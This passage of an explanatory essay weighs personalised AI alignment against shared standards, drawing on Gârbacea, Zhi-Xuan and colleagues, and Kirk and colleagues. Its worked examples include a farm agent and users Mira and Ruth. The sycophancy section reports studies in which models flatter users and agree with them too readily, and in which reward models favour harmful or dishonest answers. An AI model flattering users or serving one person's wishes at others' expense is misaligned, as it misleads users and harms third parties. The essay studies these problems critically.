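The evidence that personalisation brings large benefits is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of real chatbot ratings, however, personal information barely improved predictions. Gârbacea also cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70% after people used language models extensively, and takes this as a sign that pooled training suppresses diverse views. She may be right, but developers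 also train chatbots to be cautious about controversial subjects, and a personalised chatbot might be cautious too.

Her replies to objections vary in strength. She answers the objection that most users are already satisfied by saying that they have never tried anything better. This is fair, but users who are happy with a personalised AI that flatters them have nothing to compare it with either. When critics worry that detailed profiles make manipulation easier, she replies that pooled systems also manipulate people, by making them more alike. A common default may well push everyone in one direction, but it can't exploit one person's weaknesses. She considers the risks of personalisation manageable, though her safeguards are mostly untested proposals.

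### Standards for the job

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including its effects on other people. An agent that takes the neighbour's apples because Tom wants them is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

Social alignment can fail because operators break existing norms, as Tom does, or because a new ability makes those norms inadequate. Suppose the neighbours have always let anyone pick up fallen apples from the lane, which worked because no one could collect them all. A tireless agent could take every apple without breaking any rule. Tom's interview wouldn't reveal the problem, and his neighbours may not have thought about it yet.

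In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than to satisfy preferences, even when only one person is involved. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. Preferences are useful information about what people value, but they shift with context, experience and social pressure. A theory of how to satisfy them doesn't determine which version to satisfy, or whether any version is acceptable.

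For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who would:

- admit uncertainty about what the person wants, and not assume that a preference in one setting applies in another
- help with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best
- respect the person's deeper values, which may outweigh an immediate request, and leave room for them to change
- take other people into account, by discouraging someone who wants to do harm in anger and refusing to harm others directly

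On this view, Tom's agent should act like a good orchard worker. It would follow his instructions about which trees to pick first, but it would leave the neighbour's apples alone whatever Tom means by respect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than what they would like for themselves. If developers instead ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but their answers would be poor evidence about whether the chatbot should do it. One remedy is to give copyright holders a veto. On the farm, a veto for each neighbour would protect the apples, but it would also let one person stop the agent from clearing garbage that everyone else wants gone.

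It is hard to decide where the standards should come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train assistants on people's judgements about ideal assistance, so they would still need to elicit people's views, but about what a good assistant should do rather than what they personally prefer. People who disagree about respect may also disagree about what makes a good orchard worker, though laws and customs would give them more guidance. Established roles can also include bad norms, as the idea of a good servant often did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Where real negotiation is impractical, they would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which gives a lot of power to whoever predicts that agreement.

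The two positions lead to the same answer about Tom's apples, because Gârbacea also excludes preferences that harm others. They are more likely to differ when the user is the only person affected. Gârbacea's default is to adapt to the user, with safeguards for sensitive subjects, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask what a good assistant would do.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who has never had much may stop wanting more, and a system that satisfies their preferences will then leave them with little.

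Suppose Mira's family has never let her handle money. She tells her household assistant that she has no interest in the accounts, and that a respectful assistant would discuss them only with her brother. She is sincere and gives the same answer every time. A perfect personal reward model would penalise the assistant for mentioning Mira's own savings to her.

One common proposal is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This helps if Mira doesn't know that she has savings. It may not help if she knows all the facts but has learned not to want control. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about preferences formed in oppressive or addictive conditions. Learning not to want something is different from learning a fact, so more information may not reverse it.

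Overriding Mira's preference is also risky, because plenty of people leave the accounts to a relative out of boredom, and their answers could be identical to hers. An assistant that treated every modest preference as a result of deprivation would be insulting and often wrong. The good-assistant standard offers a middle course, in which the assistant follows her wishes day to day but tells her now and then that she can see the accounts whenever she likes, and drops the subject if she still isn't interested. These reminders are a minor inconvenience if she formed her preference freely, and they give her a chance to reconsider if she didn't.

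Adapted preferences can also distort group decisions. A rule that helps whoever has the lowest reward will pass over Mira if she has learned to be content, even when she has less than anyone else.

### Does personalisation make AI more flattering?

A more accurate reward model can make an AI worse when people prefer flattery. If Ruth gives higher ratings to answers that agree with her, a model that predicts her ratings perfectly will reward agreement even when she is mistaken. AI researchers call an AI's tendency to please its users sycophancy. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, cite earlier evidence that larger language models trained with RLHF mirrored users' opinions more than smaller ones did, and warn that personalisation could reinforce people's existing biases.

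*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested this using context from real users' interactions. It separates agreement sycophancy, in which a model agrees too readily, from perspective sycophancy, in which it reflects the user's viewpoint. In models already trained to follow human preferences, adding a memory profile of the user was associated with a further increase in agreement sycophancy. Perspective sycophancy depended on how much the context revealed about the user.

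The effect didn't appear in every model. Memory profiles didn't increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it builds them poorly, and user context didn't increase it in GPT 5.1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

It is also unclear which part of personalisation causes flattery. The model might be responding to what a profile reveals about the user, or any personal material in the prompt might make it more accommodating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment with invented users to separate these effects. It compares profiles that match the user with profiles that don't, and conversations that reveal a persona with purely analytical ones. If a stranger's profile produced as much flattery as the user's own, knowledge of the user couldn't be the main cause.

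Unlike a profile in a prompt, a personal reward model can shape the AI's training, so training on Ruth's ratings could ingrain flattery more deeply. A dialogue could instead ask whether she wants the AI to tell her when she is wrong. Many people would say yes, even if they rate agreeable answers more highly in the moment. If Ruth did too, what she says she wants would be a better guide than her ratings.

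Agreeing too much isn't the same as helping with something dangerous, so safety needs to be measured separately. The steerable reward models that Hong, Tang and Wang built often followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers. An AI trained on these models' scores could learn to be harmful for whoever supplied the examples. This doesn't show that ordinary users' profiles weaken safety. Researchers could test this by sending a chatbot the same dangerous requests with and without an innocent user's profile and comparing how often it refuses.

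### What a value profile reveals

A system can't personalise without collecting information about people, and an account of someone's values is unusually revealing. Gârbacea notes that a system may be able to infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless, such as how someone likes answers phrased.

The inferences can also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that builds numerical profiles of people's values from what they say. It took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence. From a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed, it inferred that the parent values power and conformity, though the parent may just have been tired.

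A further risk is that anyone who has a person's reward model can use it to influence them, and a more accurate model makes this more effective. Ruth may have agreed to an interview about her assistant's manners, but the owner of the resulting model could use it to predict her reaction to thousands of political messages and send her the one that scores best, without her knowing the model had been used this way.

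Deleting Ruth's data is easier with some methods than others. A verbal reward model depends on a transcript, so deleting every copy of the transcript removes the model's information about her. In a low-rank system, the company can delete her personal weights, but her choices would still have some influence on everyone's scores if they helped train the shared basis functions.

### Personal preferences within shared limits

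The usual compromise is to let people personalise an AI within limits that apply to everyone. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. Their proposal is about language models, but it would carry over to the farm roughly like this:

| Tier | Who sets it | Example for a chatbot | Example for the blue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed restrictions | The law, with the model's provider responsible for applying it | No terrorist content or threats of violence | Never take other people's property |
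| 2. Optional restrictions and requirements | The provider, or the company that builds the application | Present several views on contested topics | Enter other orchards only with the owner's permission |
| 3. Personal requirements | The user | Use a sarcastic tone | Clear garbage before picking apples |

Tom can choose anything in the third tier, but his view of apples has no effect because the first tier already rules out taking them.

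Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond putting illegal content in the first tier, they haven't worked out which principles should decide what goes in each tier. They also note that people with enough skill can run openly available models outside any company's limits. In a later article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) still call the appropriate bounds, and who decides them, a key open question.

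Gârbacea suggests drawing the line according to who is affected. Style and tone mainly affect the user, so they can vary. Accuracy and safety also affect other people, so they should stay the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects fall in between and need safeguards. This works well for clear cases, but many effects on society come from private choices that add up. One person who asks for news from a single political viewpoint does little harm, but if millions do, they may lose the shared facts they need to argue productively, a danger Gârbacea herself describes.

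Every option for who sets the limits has weaknesses. Laws can have democratic backing, but they differ between countries and give little guidance on whether a robot may cross a boundary to pick up litter. Companies can act faster, but Kirk and colleagues complain that a few developers, and often fewer than 100 paid annotators, have decided how AI should behave for everyone. Under Coyne's authority model, a representative group would decide contested questions, and the company would have to follow its decisions.

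In Coyne's terms, the participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey gave evidence but didn't exercise authority, because the company chose which changes to make. That is fine if the company is open about it. Coyne worries that a company could claim to have handed a decision to the public while keeping control of it, and so appear less responsible for any harm. He also sees an advantage in openly leaving some decisions to developers, because it is then clear whom to blame.

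Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to find it much easier to agree on a few norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The farm example partly supports this. Most of the neighbours would probably agree that the agent shouldn't take their apples, and Tom might agree too once he pictured someone else's agent in his own trees. They would find it harder to agree about garbage, since some want the agent to clear it up and others don't want it to cross the boundary at all. The agent has to do something while they argue. If it stays at home until they agree, the people who care most about boundaries get their way without persuading anyone.
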